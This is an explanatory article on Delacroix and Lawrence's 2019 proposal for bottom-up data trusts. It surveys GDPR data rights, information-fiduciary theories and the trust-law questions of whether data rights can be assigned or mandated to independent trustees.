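# Delacroix and Lawrence's 2019 proposal for bottom-up data trusts

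## Power over personal data and the remedies on offer before 2019

A bottom-up data trust is a legal arrangement in which people pool the rights that data protection law gives them over their personal data and place those rights with trustees to exercise on their behalf. Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar then at the University of Birmingham and the Alan Turing Institute, and Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, set out the idea in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), an article in International Data Privacy Law. They argued that independent trustees could bargain with the companies and public bodies that use personal data, and that people should be free to choose among many trusts. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a programme that began at Cambridge in 2020, credits the article as the first to delineate data trusts in this bottom-up sense.

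The proposal joins two bodies of law. The first, data protection law, uses "data subjects" for the people whom personal data is about and "data controllers" for the organisations that decide why and how to process it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018 and remains in UK law in amended form, gives data subjects rights against controllers. The main ones are access (obtaining a copy of one's data), portability (moving it to another service) and erasure (making the controller delete it).

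Trusts originated in England some 700 years ago. A settlor transfers a right to a trustee, who must use it for a beneficiary or a set purpose. The settlor and the beneficiary can be the same person, and in a bottom-up data trust they usually would be. The trustee has a fiduciary duty of undivided loyalty to the beneficiary's interests, which is much stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Trustees may charge a fee, but they may not let their own interests conflict with the beneficiary's. If a dispute reaches court, the trustees must show that they acted loyally and prudently.

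### Origins

Lawrence's idea for data trusts came out of conversations about data ethics in February and March 2015 with Jonathan Price, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers. He published it the next year in two articles, one on his website and one in the Guardian, *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears*. His main example was a deal in which the Royal Free, a British hospital trust (a type of public health body, unrelated to trusts in the legal sense), shared the records of up to 1.6 million patients with the AI company Google DeepMind. The hospital relied on implicit consent and did not have to tell individual patients about it. Lawrence accepted that pooling the records could improve medicine, but he was troubled that nobody in the arrangement acted for the patients alone, because the company had business interests and a clinician might have a research career to consider.

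Lawrence called such arrangements data "feudalism" and contrasted them with the land societies of Victorian Britain. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men who owned freehold land. The societies pooled their members' resources to buy large tracts that no member could have afforded alone, then divided them into plots whose owners could vote.

Lawrence wrote in the Guardian in 2016 that a data trust would have a duty of care and would respect a form of data ownership. Three years later, he and Delacroix rejected both ideas because they thought reasonable care was too weak a standard and ownership was the wrong foundation.

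### What the paper takes the problem to be

Delacroix and Lawrence begin with how aggregating data shifts bargaining power towards the controller. A controller with data on many people can devote time and expertise to processing it. Each of those people has supplied data to many organisations, including brokers they have never heard of, and has neither the time nor the skill to work out what each one is doing. Usually the individual can only agree or refuse. On a social media site this may mean reading long terms on joining and again whenever they change, and people whose community meets on the site may feel that they have to accept them. Sometimes the individual doesn't get even that choice, because a controller that obtains data indirectly need not contact the person concerned if doing so would take disproportionate effort.

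Legal rights do little to correct the imbalance of power over personal data when hardly anyone uses them. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study of access requests in which some large organisations reported that they had never received one, although the right of access had existed for more than fifteen years.

Delacroix and Lawrence are concerned with a harm that builds up slowly. An applicant can notice and contest a refused mortgage, but most decisions that organisations make using personal data are too small to be worth contesting. Over years, these decisions can together change the course of a person's life, and the person's recorded past comes to limit who they can become. Delacroix and Lawrence describe this as a loss of "authorship" over the social self, the self that one presents to other people. Following the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, they count exploiting people's vulnerability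 to this loss as a form of social cruelty, akin to taking advantage of the old or the ill.

Remedies after the event are poorly suited to such a harm, because there is no single decision to appeal and money does not restore what the person has lost. Delacroix and Lawrence give Equifax, an American credit-monitoring company, as an example of late enforcement. Thieves took the personal information of more than 140 million people from its network, and the UK regulator later fined its British arm £500,000, the maximum under the law then in force. The fine gave nobody a say in how credit agencies use data.

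The diagnosis is more convincing about bargaining power than about the social self. It is hard to dispute that controllers know more and have the stronger bargaining position, and the preamble to the GDPR itself refers to an imbalance. The claim about the social self is philosophical, and Delacroix and Lawrence offer no measurement of how far small automated decisions narrow people's lives. Yet this claim is their main reason for thinking that compensation fails to address the real problem.

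### Ownership, contract and regulation

One intuitive remedy is to make people the owners of their data, and some early advocates of privacy law wanted to rely heavily on property. Ownership appeals because it would give people the kind of control a homeowner has. Nobody may enter a home without the owner's agreement, and a court will order a trespasser to stay out. Someone who owned their data in this way could refuse access to it or set a price.

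Delacroix and Lawrence answer with a comparison from the legal scholar Barbara Evans, in which data is more like a river than a house. The nearest property rights are riparian rights, which belong to people whose land borders the water. Such an owner may use the river but cannot keep it from everyone else, has to respect neighbours upstream and downstream, and must sometimes give way to the public good. The GDPR already has rules of this kind. A researcher may decline a request for erasure if deletion would seriously impair the study, much as a right to navigate a river may override a farmer's right to irrigate from it. Owning data would therefore give people much less control than the comparison with a house suggests. Most people also lack the time and knowledge to monitor what happens to their data, whoever owns it.

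Defenders of data property have a partial reply. The American scholar Paul Schwartz argued only for a limited property right, and the river comparison does not rule that out. The objection that people lack the time and knowledge to exercise their rights applies equally to every right they must exercise alone, including those in the GDPR. An owner could also hand property to a trustee as easily as a data subject could hand over data rights. The argument does show that ownership would achieve little without somebody competent to exercise it.

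People disagree about what personal data they would share and on what terms, and contracts can accommodate those differences where a general rule cannot. Eugene Volokh, a scholar of free speech law, argued in 2000 that contract could protect privacy without giving people a legal right to stop others from speaking about them, a right he found troubling. Delacroix and Lawrence also value choice, which is why they want many trusts. But a person who clicks "accept" has not negotiated anything, and a contract with one company does not protect them from a data broker they have never dealt with.

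Regulation such as the GDPR responds to that weakness. It places duties on controllers that they cannot remove in the small print, and it protects even people who never read the small print. Delacroix and Lawrence consider such regulation necessary and want to keep it, but they think it is insufficient because a single set of rules has to serve people with very different attitudes to the same risk, and because rights that people exercise individually do not change the balance of power. They accept that the GDPR's provision for some collective redress could make complaints easier to bring, but redress comes only after the harm.

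### "Data trusts" between organisations

The phrase "data trust" already had another meaning. In their 2017 review of Britain's AI industry, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti used it for a repeatable framework of terms and mechanisms for sharing data between organisations that hold it and those that want to build AI. Standard terms would help organisations with little legal support, which may avoid sharing or obtaining useful data for fear of breaking the law.

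Delacroix and Lawrence accept all this but object to the name, in a passage headed "When 'Trust' is used as a marketing tool". Hall and Pesenti's kind of framework needs no trustee and no duty of loyalty, and it need not involve the people the data is about. In 2019 lawyers working for the Open Data Institute, a British body that promotes data sharing, also proposed building data trusts out of contracts or companies, arguing that data could not be the subject of a legal trust. The institute has since acknowledged, in *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people*, that people in the field use the same term for different approaches. The confusion matters because a "data trust" in Hall and Pesenti's sense could have served the Royal Free and DeepMind well and still left the patients with no more say than they had.

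### Making the collector loyal

Two earlier proposals would have required loyalty from the organisations that collect the data. According to Delacroix and Lawrence, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards was the first to see, in 2004, that trust law might suit a resource built up from many small contributions. In her scheme, a trust arises by implication whenever someone shares personal data with a collector, and the collector becomes the trustee. Its great advantage is that people are covered without having to sign up. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a collector with its own plans for the data cannot give the undivided loyalty that the law expects of a trustee.

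Delacroix and Lawrence add in a footnote that Edwards used the trust mainly to justify a "privacy tax" on data collectors, which could operate without trust law. This weakens their objection somewhat, because a government could levy such a tax even on a thoroughly disloyal company. To oppose the tax itself, they would have to rely on the claim that money is the wrong remedy.

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), the American constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin looked for a way to protect digital privacy that American courts would not strike down under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law forbids doctors and lawyers to use their clients' secrets against them, even without a contractual promise. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), the article that Delacroix and Lawrence criticise, develops the theory that some online businesses have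 a similar relationship with their users and should have similar duties.

In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), Balkin argued that social media companies should owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, and that anyone who received the data from them should have to accept the same duties. He applied this to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, where a data scientist used a personality quiz to reach the data of 300,000 Facebook users and, through them, of an estimated 87 million of their friends. By Balkin's account, Facebook failed in all three duties because it did not vet its partners properly, let outsiders manipulate its users for profit, and did too little to recover the data once it knew. The duties would apply whatever a privacy policy said, which Balkin thought important because users cannot judge the cumulative risk of many small permissions. Delacroix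 and Lawrence make a very similar point.

Delacroix and Lawrence disagree with Balkin's comparison of platforms to doctors. A doctor may charge for treatment, but she breaches her duty if she owns shares in a drug company and profits from what she prescribes. They see a platform that makes its money from users' data as similar to the doctor with the shares. Balkin had written that providers' duties should not be too broad, because providers might then be unable to earn anything from the data. Delacroix and Lawrence take this as a sign that his scheme cannot work. They argue that a company has to maximise the value of the data for its shareholders, and cannot do so while owing undivided loyalty to the people the data is about.

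Delacroix and Lawrence also objected that Balkin's duties covered only people in a contractual relationship with a digital company. For everyone else, he wanted companies to bear the social costs of their algorithms, as a polluter might, but Delacroix and Lawrence doubted that anyone could put a figure on the cost of treating people as undesirable. Balkin later addressed the gap in coverage in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020). He proposed that companies accept fiduciary duties towards anyone whose data they collect in the course of business, in return for keeping their legal immunity for what users post.

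The conflict of interest is the harder problem. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised it independently and at greater length in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They observed that Facebook benefits when users are hooked and when divisive material spreads. Delaware law, under which the big American platforms are incorporated, requires directors to serve the shareholders. So either the directors breach that duty to protect users, or the duty to users shrinks until it no longer threatens the firm's value. Khan and Pozen also feared that the idea of information fiduciaries would make lawmakers complacent about the platforms' market power.

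Balkin replied in 2020 that his model is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders, even though it would transform existing business models. The corporate lawyer Andrew Tuch set out the argument in detail in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, while under Balkin's scheme the corporation itself would owe duties to users, so no one party would owe duties to both shareholders and users. Directors must in any case keep the corporation within the law, even when a breach would be profitable. Once a statute created duties to users, Delaware law would require directors to ensure the company honoured them.

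Directors also run little risk by treating users well. Courts defer to their judgment of what benefits shareholders. Tuch reports only one case outside takeovers in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value, *Dodge v. Ford* in 1919. He also points out that Goldman Sachs, a Delaware company with its own shareholders, manages more than $1 trillion for customers to whom it owes fiduciary duties.

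This reply succeeds as a matter of law, at least for American companies, so Delacroix and Lawrence were wrong to call incompatibility "the only logical conclusion". But the economic conflict remains. Tuch himself quotes a Morgan Stanley executive's remark that bankers are all "totally conflicted", so the example from finance shows that fiduciary duties can coexist with a strong profit motive, but it shows much less about how well they restrain it. He concedes that strict duties might force platforms to change how they do business, which he thinks could be good, and notes that the profit motive would strain any other kind of regulation too.

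Fiduciaries can usually ask for informed consent to a conflict of interest, as lawyers do with their clients, and Tuch expects, as part of his defence, that platforms would do the same. Users would probably get another box to tick, and Delacroix and Lawrence's original complaint was about this kind of ill-informed, yes-or-no consent. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a related duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) and would avoid this problem by making waivers invalid.

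Serwin, Richards and colleagues, in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, say that Tuch has only partly addressed Khan and Pozen's critique. They argue that Delaware law already obliges directors to oversee how a company uses data, since careless use exposes the company to legal risk. But directors owe that duty to the company, and it gives data subjects no right of their own to enforce.

A company can owe its users limited loyalty, with a duty not to manipulate them or pass their data to people who will. Balkin does not ask for much more, and he says social media companies' duties would be narrower than a doctor's or a lawyer's. Delacroix and Lawrence want somebody to negotiate the terms on which a company gets the data. A platform under Balkin's duties would still be a party to that negotiation, so it could hardly represent its users in it.

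## The proposal: many competing trusts run by independent trustees

Delacroix and Lawrence want the negotiator to have no commercial interest in the data. In their scheme, each member chooses to join a trust, as a settlor and usually also as a beneficiary, whereas Edwards's implied trusts would have covered people automatically.

A trust's founding terms set out what its members want from their data, how much risk they will accept, and how much say they have after joining. Some trusts might require trustees to consult members continuously, and would work much like cooperatives, with fiduciary duties as extra protection. Others might leave most decisions to the trustees, or automatically follow default principles drawn up by a government body.

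The trustees then exercise the members' rights, negotiate the conditions on which controllers use members' data, and check that the controllers comply. Someone joining a social media site would tell it which trust they belonged to instead of having to study its terms, and the site would handle their data as it had agreed with the trustees.

This is an unusual job for a trustee. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes in *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) that people normally put property in trust because it is already valuable and needs looking after. One person's data rights give them almost no bargaining power, so a data trust has to create most of the value by pooling many people's rights. Trustees must also make sure that the data is the member's to give. A member with a camera at home, for example, may have recorded other people.

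If the trustees fail in their duties, a court can step in on the members' behalf. Once a member brings a claim, the trustees have to justify their conduct, so the member does not need to prove disloyalty from records that only the trustees hold. But a member must first suspect that something is wrong, and the Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that members could easily spot a fault in a complex data transaction.

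### Why there should be many trusts

People disagree about how their data should be used. Delacroix and Lawrence imagine one trust that gives some organisations free access to data for the public good, another that seeks the highest financial return, and a third that keeps its members' risks as low as possible. Someone whose views changed could switch trusts, which would have to be easier than taking assets out of a traditional trust usually is.

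Delacroix and Lawrence also expect competition between trusts to encourage public debate, because comparing trusts would show people that there are several reasonable ways to handle personal data. They expect competition to help the rules keep up with changing opinion too, since a trust with popular terms would attract members and gain influence over data controllers.

Delacroix and Lawrence's clearest example is medical research. Researchers usually ask patients for consent one study at a time, sometimes when the patient is facing a serious diagnosis. The terms of consent differ between studies, so the data are often hard to combine, even when a patient meant to share them widely. A person who had chosen a trust while healthy would have decided how to share their data under less pressure, and the trust's terms could cover many studies.

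The financial trusts are harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Delacroix and Lawrence hold that money cannot make up for losing control of one's social self, yet they would let a trust sell access to data whose use causes that loss. They could reply that members of such a trust have at least chosen this arrangement and can leave it.

Competition can also weaken trusts' bargaining power, because a trust negotiates best when it represents many people. The largest trust may therefore be able to offer the best terms and draw members away from trusts whose values they prefer. The Ada Lovelace Institute could not see how enough competition would emerge. As a partial answer, Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that specialised trusts, such as one that handles only health data, could negotiate with general trusts to share in the benefits of a large dataset.

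It is also unclear whether people should belong to more than one trust. Participants at a September 2019 workshop in Cambridge, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to organise, asked whether joining several would defeat the purpose of protection (The Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum, *Data Trusts*, 2019). Even if their trustees were perfectly loyal, two trusts might each release a dataset that is harmless by itself but reveals something sensitive when combined with the other.

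### Four conditions, and the gaps in the GDPR

Delacroix and Lawrence set four conditions for a thriving system of trusts:

1. Creating a new trust must be fairly simple.
2. Members' data must be secure.
3. Members' data must be portable between computer systems.
4. It must be possible to erase members' data from any particular system.

Portability lets trustees reward organisations that respect the trust's terms, and erasure lets them withdraw data from those that don't.

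A trust need not store data itself, which matters because few people know how to build secure data systems. Some trusts could rent storage from a commercial supplier. Others could leave it to a trust that specialises in running servers, and concentrate on deciding who may use the data and for what. In a fully decentralised trust, the data would stay where it already was, perhaps in a container that the member controls, and the trustees would hold only the power to exercise rights over it. Participants at the 2019 workshop thought this would be safer, because a central store attracts attackers and makes it easier to identify individuals. Trustees who handle the data themselves may also become data controllers under the GDPR, with the legal duties that follow.

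The conditions on portability and erasure depend on legislation, and Delacroix and Lawrence accepted that the GDPR only partly meets them. They also thought trustees would need new legislation to exercise these rights on members' behalf.

The right of access, in Article 15, is the broadest and covers all of a person's data. But the controller has a month to supply the data and may do so in a format that software cannot easily process. Delacroix and Lawrence would like trusts to get answers in milliseconds, through a direct connection between computers.

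Article 20, on portability, requires a machine-readable format, but it applies only to data that the person has "provided", actively or passively, and only if the controller relies on consent or a contract to process it. Many controllers rely instead on their "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets them process data without asking when their reasons outweigh the person's interests. People can't use Article 20 to move data processed on that basis.

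Article 17 of the GDPR grants erasure only in certain circumstances. A controller that relies on legitimate interests rather than consent can refuse to erase data if it shows that those interests override the objection. Trustees might therefore find it hardest to withdraw data from controllers that never asked for consent.

Data subjects' rights are weakest over what a controller infers about them. In an example from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a pupil using an online learning platform could take their homework and test answers elsewhere, but the company might claim its model's conclusions about how the pupil learns best as its intellectual property. Even where inferences count as personal data, the pupil's rights over them are limited. The Institute suggests that trustees could argue for a broader interpretation of the right to data portability, and a body representing thousands of pupils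 would be better placed to do so than one family.

Part of the problem is how organisations respond to access requests. The study Delacroix and Lawrence cite found that a substantial proportion of the organisations approached did not comply with the law, and that a second request sometimes produced data withheld the first time. Professional trustees could do a great deal about this, because they would know what to ask for and would keep asking, but they could do much less where a right does not cover the data.

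Trusts would also have to work within legal limits. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest, for instance, that legislation might require every trust to share certain kinds of health data. They firmly believe that a society may oblige people to contribute to a greater good. Under such a law, even members of the most cautious trust would have to share that data, so people would have less freedom in choosing a trust than the comparison with shopping around implies.

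### A loyalty card, from joining to leaving

Supermarket loyalty cards record much of what a household eats. Nutrition researchers traditionally ask people to report their own diets, and people tend to adjust their answers towards what they think they ought to eat. Loyalty card records could correct this, but researchers have made little use of them because the schemes' terms do not normally provide for medical research. Delacroix and Lawrence propose that a trust could agree in advance to release the records under certain conditions. The rules they describe imply roughly the following steps, although they do not follow a single member through the process.

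A shopper joins a trust whose terms allow medical researchers to use her shopping records and forbid any other use. The trustees ask the supermarket for the records under Article 20. If the loyalty scheme runs on consent or a contract, the supermarket has to supply her purchases in machine-readable form, and the trustees can make the same request to every other shop where she has a card. If a supermarket relies on legitimate interests, the trustees must use the right of access instead, wait up to a month and perhaps convert the records into a usable format. Either way, she probably cannot transfer the supermarket's guesses about her, such as whether she is on a diet.

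A research group then asks the trust for data on diet and heart disease. The trustees check the study against the trust's terms, negotiate safeguards and release the relevant members' records. They might insist that only health professionals see the records. Because the researchers deal with one body instead of thousands of shoppers, Delacroix and Lawrence think trusts could open up large datasets as well as protect people.

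The shopper has agreed to a type of research and may never hear of this study. The GDPR already permits some of this, because its preamble allows consent to cover a whole area of research. But the arrangement depends heavily on what she understands when she joins. If she only skimmed the trust's terms, her consent is little better informed than if she had given it by clicking on a supermarket's form, although she now has trustees with a duty to act in her interests. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that trustees could borrow from medical ethics, which has long dealt with how to make consent meaningful.

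Some years later she decides she would prefer a more cautious trust. According to the Data Trusts Initiative's *Response to the consultation on the Data Governance Act* (2021), founders can design a trust so that members can withdraw their rights. Her old trustees stop releasing her data, and her new ones ask the researchers to erase what they have. The researchers may be able to rely on the GDPR's exception for research, and their published findings will stand. Her partner has also used the card, so the records do not show which purchases were hers. She can control her future data fairly well but only partly undo what the first trust did.

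### Genetic data and credit records

Data from a shared loyalty card concerns more than one person, and the problems this causes are much worse with genetic data. A person's genome carries information about their relatives, who may not have agreed to share it. It can reveal that a child's presumed father is not the biological one, and police have identified suspects through distant cousins who uploaded their DNA to genealogy sites. The ordinary rights of access, portability and erasure suit such data badly because they are designed for data that belongs to one person.

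Delacroix and Lawrence do not claim to solve this. They suggest a family trust, in which someone might place their genomic data for the benefit of their children or other relatives, so that the settlor and the beneficiaries would be different people. The trustees would then have to consider the relatives' interests. But those interests may conflict, as when one sibling wants to know about their parentage and another does not. The trust also could not stop a cousin who had not joined from uploading their own genome.

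Individuals are easy to identify in credit records, but their rights over the data are weak. Banks pass information about their customers to credit reference agencies, and lenders consult it before granting a loan or a credit card. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that this protects lenders from dishonest applicants. The agencies rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, so the right to portability does not apply, and they can usually refuse requests for erasure. That leaves trustees with the right to be told how an agency uses the data. Delacroix and Lawrence think trustees could use this right to press for openness and to speak for members when agencies draft their terms.

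This would be useful work, though a consumer group could do much of it without a trust. Trustees can't credibly threaten to withdraw data that an agency can lawfully keep. Even if the law let them withdraw a member's records, the member might then be unable to borrow.

### Uptake, exit and accountability

Delacroix and Lawrence worry that few people would join a trust, because many people do not realise that companies collect most of their data passively, through tracking devices in their surroundings. If only those who already understood the risks signed up, trusts would help the people who needed it least.

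A modest remedy would be to make large data controllers tell people that trusts exist. A stronger one would be to assign everyone who had not made a choice to a publicly funded default trust, perhaps organised around local needs. Delacroix and Lawrence compare this with default pension schemes, which governments justify by saying that people find long-term risks hard to judge. They are wary of the paternalism involved, so they would want it to be very easy to leave, with frequent reminders about other trusts and regular reviews of whether the default terms still served the people assigned to them.

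The comparison with pensions is of limited help because nearly everyone wants an income in old age, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence argue for many trusts because people want different things from their data. A default trust would have to adopt one attitude to risk for everyone who had not expressed their own. Defaults usually work because most people stay in them, but if that happened here, whoever wrote the trust's terms would be setting something close to the uniform policy that the proposal was meant to replace.

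Leaving a trust raises the problem of shared data again, because many household devices record several people at once. Delacroix and Lawrence note that data controllers already face this problem, and they would let each trust set its own rules for separating the data. This is workable, but people comparing trusts would need to read the rules on leaving as well as those on sharing.

Delacroix and Lawrence also ask whether trusts might make it easier to trace data back to individuals. Phones, for example, can regularly change the identifier they broadcast to stop anyone tracking their owners. Trustees who wanted to exercise rights over the data trail such a phone leaves would first have to link it to a member. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust could use differential privacy, a family of techniques that add statistical noise to hide any one person's contribution. These techniques can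 protect people when a trust releases results, but trustees cannot use them to work out whose trail it is.

The largest unresolved questions in the proposal concern the trustees. A trustee's duty of loyalty is of limited use to members harmed by careless handling of their data if the trustee cannot afford to compensate them. Delacroix and Lawrence ask, but do not settle, whether trustees should carry liability insurance and who would pay for it, whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors, and whether a regulator should set training requirements and a code of conduct.

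Two years later, the trustee's role was still the clearest gap between theory and practice, according to Lawrence and a co-author's introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, which included a survey of 45 practitioners and researchers. Since then, at least one regulator has licensed a specialist trustee. According to *Data Trust Company Limited*, a profile published by Jersey's technology agency, Digital Jersey, the company holds contractual rights connected with identity checks and never handles the raw data. The island's financial regulator, the JFSC, lists it under the general class for trustees of express trusts in an entry also titled *Data Trust Company Limited*. The company's first trust serves a set purpose and does not pool members' data rights, so it shows that a trustee can operate under existing financial regulation,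 but not that a bottom-up trust can.

Trustees' pay affects their independence. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers funding trusts through fees from members, fees from organisations that use the data, and public or private funding. Members' fees could keep out poorer people. If organisations paid to use the data, a trust would earn more by sharing more, and a trust that existed to restrict sharing would have little to sell. Trustees funded this way would face a milder version of the conflict of interest that led Delacroix and Lawrence to reject platforms as fiduciaries.

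## Whether data rights can be held in trust

The proposal works only if trustees can take control of their members' data rights. That depends on whether a trustee can legally hold data, or a right over data, for somebody else, and whether a trustee can exercise rights that the GDPR gives to the data subject.

### The legal report and the client account

The Open Data Institute's lawyers, from Queen Mary University of London and the firms BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons, rejected trust law in *Data trusts: legal and governance considerations* (2019) because they did not regard data as the kind of property that a trust requires. They also had two practical objections. Trustees must consider only the beneficiaries, so they could not release data for a socially useful purpose that did not benefit them. Trustees also may not profit from their position unless the trust's terms allow it, which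 would deter companies that hoped to gain from sharing data. The institute took the advice and, according to Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' news service, called UK trust law "inappropriate" for data trusts.

English courts have often refused to treat information as property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a database of magazine subscribers refused to hand it over until its client paid the bill, as a garage may keep a car until the owner pays for repairs. The Court of Appeal ruled that no such right exists over digital files, because they are not tangible property.

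Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust does not need to hold data, because what a trustee holds is always a right. Even in a trust of land, the trustee holds the legal title. Their best example is a solicitor's client account. Suppose a client gives a solicitor £200,000 to buy a house, and the solicitor pays it into the account. The bank now owes the solicitor £200,000. The solicitor holds that right to payment on trust for the client, and may use it only as the client instructs. The arrangement involves no physical object. By the same reasoning, a trustee could hold a shopper's right to obtain her records from a supermarket, although neither the trustee nor the shopper owns the records.

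The Oxford property lawyer Ben McFarlane, who had commented on their paper, defended this view in a 2019 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, *Data Trusts and Defining Property*. He argues that "property" means different things in different parts of the law. A right to be paid £100 counts as property when deciding whether it can be held on trust, but not when deciding whether an outsider who interferes with it is automatically liable. Cases like *Your Response* therefore do not rule out data trusts. A trust mainly requires a specific right that the trustee holds. McFarlane doubts that a mere freedom, such as the freedom to walk down the street, would qualify. Rights under the GDPR are more promising because data controllers owe the corresponding duties.

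Lau, Penner and Wong, three lawyers at the National University of Singapore, dealt with the practical objections in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts* (2019). They point out that a charitable trust can serve the public, and that useful research counts as a charitable purpose if the trust shares the results, even if some readers go on to make money from them. A trustee may also be a beneficiary, as long as there is at least one other beneficiary.

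The objection about profit has little force against a bottom-up trust. The legal report warns that strict duties would deter companies with a stake in the data from becoming trustees, but Delacroix and Lawrence want to keep those companies out.

In English law, the fact that data is not property fairly clearly does not prevent a trust of rights over it. But a data trust differs from a solicitor's client account. The solicitor has a right against the bank because the solicitor opened the account, so nobody had to transfer that right. A data right belongs to the data subject from the start, so a trustee can hold it only if the data subject can assign it. McFarlane calls this "a big 'if'". If people could assign their data rights, he writes, a trustee could assert the rights of many data subjects together, much as a bond trustee acts for everyone who has lent money to the same borrower.

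### Rights that are too personal to give away

Some rights cannot be held in trust. Lau and colleagues give the rights to vote and to choose whom to marry as clear examples. For other rights, they say, common law courts ask whether the right is "personal" to its holder, often when the holder has died or become insolvent. If an employee goes bankrupt after losing a job, damages for wrongful dismissal can go to the creditors, but the right to ask for the job back after an unfair dismissal stays with the employee.

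Delacroix and Lawrence see no obvious public policy reason to treat data rights like the vote. They also distinguish them from a licence to practise dentistry, which a Canadian court considered too closely tied to the dentist. But they also argue that data protection rests on human rights and that money is a poor remedy for the harm, which makes data rights look quite personal. On that view, the right of access is more like the right to ask for a job back than a claim for damages. It would be strange if a bankrupt woman's creditors could demand her medical records from her doctor.

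In *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts*, João Marinotti argues that American trust law does not allow a general trust covering everything people call "data," which includes personal information, digital files and trade secrets. He thinks it is premature to promote such trusts before settling which kinds of data, if any, can be trust property.

Delacroix and Lawrence can avoid part of this criticism because their trusts would hold rights granted by legislation, and they accept that the scope of those rights limits what a trust can do in each country. The Data Trusts Initiative also treats rights that people can place in trust as a prerequisite. But Marinotti also argues that if data trusts need new legislation, their supporters must show that the trusts are better than other reforms that would need legislation. This argument applies to Delacroix and Lawrence even in Britain, since they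 call for legislation themselves.

### Trusts set up by organisations that hold data

Lau and colleagues conclude that the trust is "a perfectly suitable vehicle" for managing data. Their paper gives the most detailed account of how a data trust could work under ordinary trust law.

In their first example, two imaginary companies want to combine their data to run a city's trains better and perhaps to sell apps. Telco has data on where its mobile phone customers go, and Transhub has data on how people use the trains. They set up a third company as trustee and sign contracts giving it continuing access to both datasets. The trustee holds those contractual rights on trust for Telco and Transhub. It can pass the rights on to other companies that analyse the data, and Telco and Transhub share the profits. Telco and Transhub own the trustee and control it, either by appointing its directors or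 through a committee that instructs them.

The second example is a charitable trust. The British Trust for Ornithology could give a trustee access to the records it has collected from birdwatchers, and the trustee could then let researchers use them on suitable terms, much as a library does.

In both cases, the organisation that holds the data creates the trust. The passengers whose movements Telco records are neither settlors nor beneficiaries. Their role comes from data protection law, which may require their consent and lets them withdraw it. Lau and colleagues say that a trustee must respect a withdrawal even if the terms of the trust require the trustee to use the data. This gives the passengers some protection, but nobody in the trust has a duty to pursue their interests.

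The models also avoid the problem of assignment. Telco signs a contract that gives the trustee a new right, just as opening a bank account gives the solicitor one, so no existing right has to be transferred. A bottom-up trust could do the same with any supermarket willing to sign. The proposal relies on data rights because many controllers would be unwilling, and a trustee needs some way to put pressure on them.

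Lau and colleagues use family photographs to illustrate another way to avoid the need for assignment. A person can send digital files to a trustee and set conditions on their use. Similarly, a shopper could request her records from the supermarket and deposit them with a trust. This would be enough if the trust aimed only to share data with researchers. However, the trust would hold only a copy. The supermarket would still have the original, and only the shopper could ask it to erase that.

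### *Don King v Warren*

English courts have allowed trusts of rights that cannot be assigned. In *Don King Productions v Warren* (1999), the boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren had formed a partnership, but some of Warren's contracts with boxers were not assignable. The Court of Appeal ruled that Warren could hold the benefit of these contracts on trust for the partnership. In *Barbados Trust v Bank of Zambia* (2007), the same court accepted that a company could declare a trust over a debt it could not assign.

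Delacroix and Lawrence cite *Don King* as evidence that a trust can hold almost any right. The case supports them less than it seems to, because Warren already held the contracts and became their trustee. Lau and colleagues, who do not think the case was well reasoned, explain in a footnote that only the original holder of such a right can be its trustee.

If data rights are like Warren's contracts, only a shopper can be the trustee of her own right of access. She would usually be the beneficiary too, and nobody can be both the sole trustee and the sole beneficiary of a trust. She could instead declare that she held the right for all the members together, but the independent professional at the centre of the proposal would still hold no rights. A trust with 10,000 members would have 10,000 trustees, each holding one person's rights, and most of them would have no more time or expertise than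 before.

Lau and colleagues mention an arrangement that might restore the professional's role. Trust law allows a "custodian trustee" to hold the right while a "managing trustee" makes the decisions. Each member could be the custodian of her own data rights, with a professional managing them all. This structure is awkward for thousands of people. The supermarket also owes its duties to the shopper, so the managing trustee would need her to sign each request or authorise the trustee to make requests in her name.

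### Acting under a mandate

This kind of authority is a mandate. The member keeps the right and lets someone else exercise it for her, whereas an assignment transfers the right to that person. Delacroix and Lawrence do not distinguish between the two. They write that their proposal hinges on "assigning" data rights to a trustee, but when they discuss the problem, they ask whether people can "mandate" those rights.

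Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that people could not yet place their data rights in trust. They relied on Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets a data subject mandate certain non-profit bodies to complain to a regulator or go to court, and in some cases to claim compensation. It does not mention access, portability or erasure. They therefore called for new legislation, which they thought an EU country could probably pass without breaching EU law because it would not change controllers' obligations. They also pointed out that a data trust built from contracts or companies would face the same obstacle if it exercised people's data rights for them.

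Article 80 would not suit every trust even if it covered all the data rights. It requires the body representing data subjects to be non-profit, have objectives in the public interest and be active in data protection. A commercial trustee seeking the highest return for its members would not qualify.

Delacroix later took a different view. In *Intermediating data rights exercises* (2022), Alexandra Giannopoulou, Jef Ausloos, Delacroix and Heleen Janssen argued that people can already mandate others to exercise their data rights, although the GDPR does not expressly say so. They would keep those rights, and contract law and fiduciary duties could govern the relationship between them and whoever acts for them.

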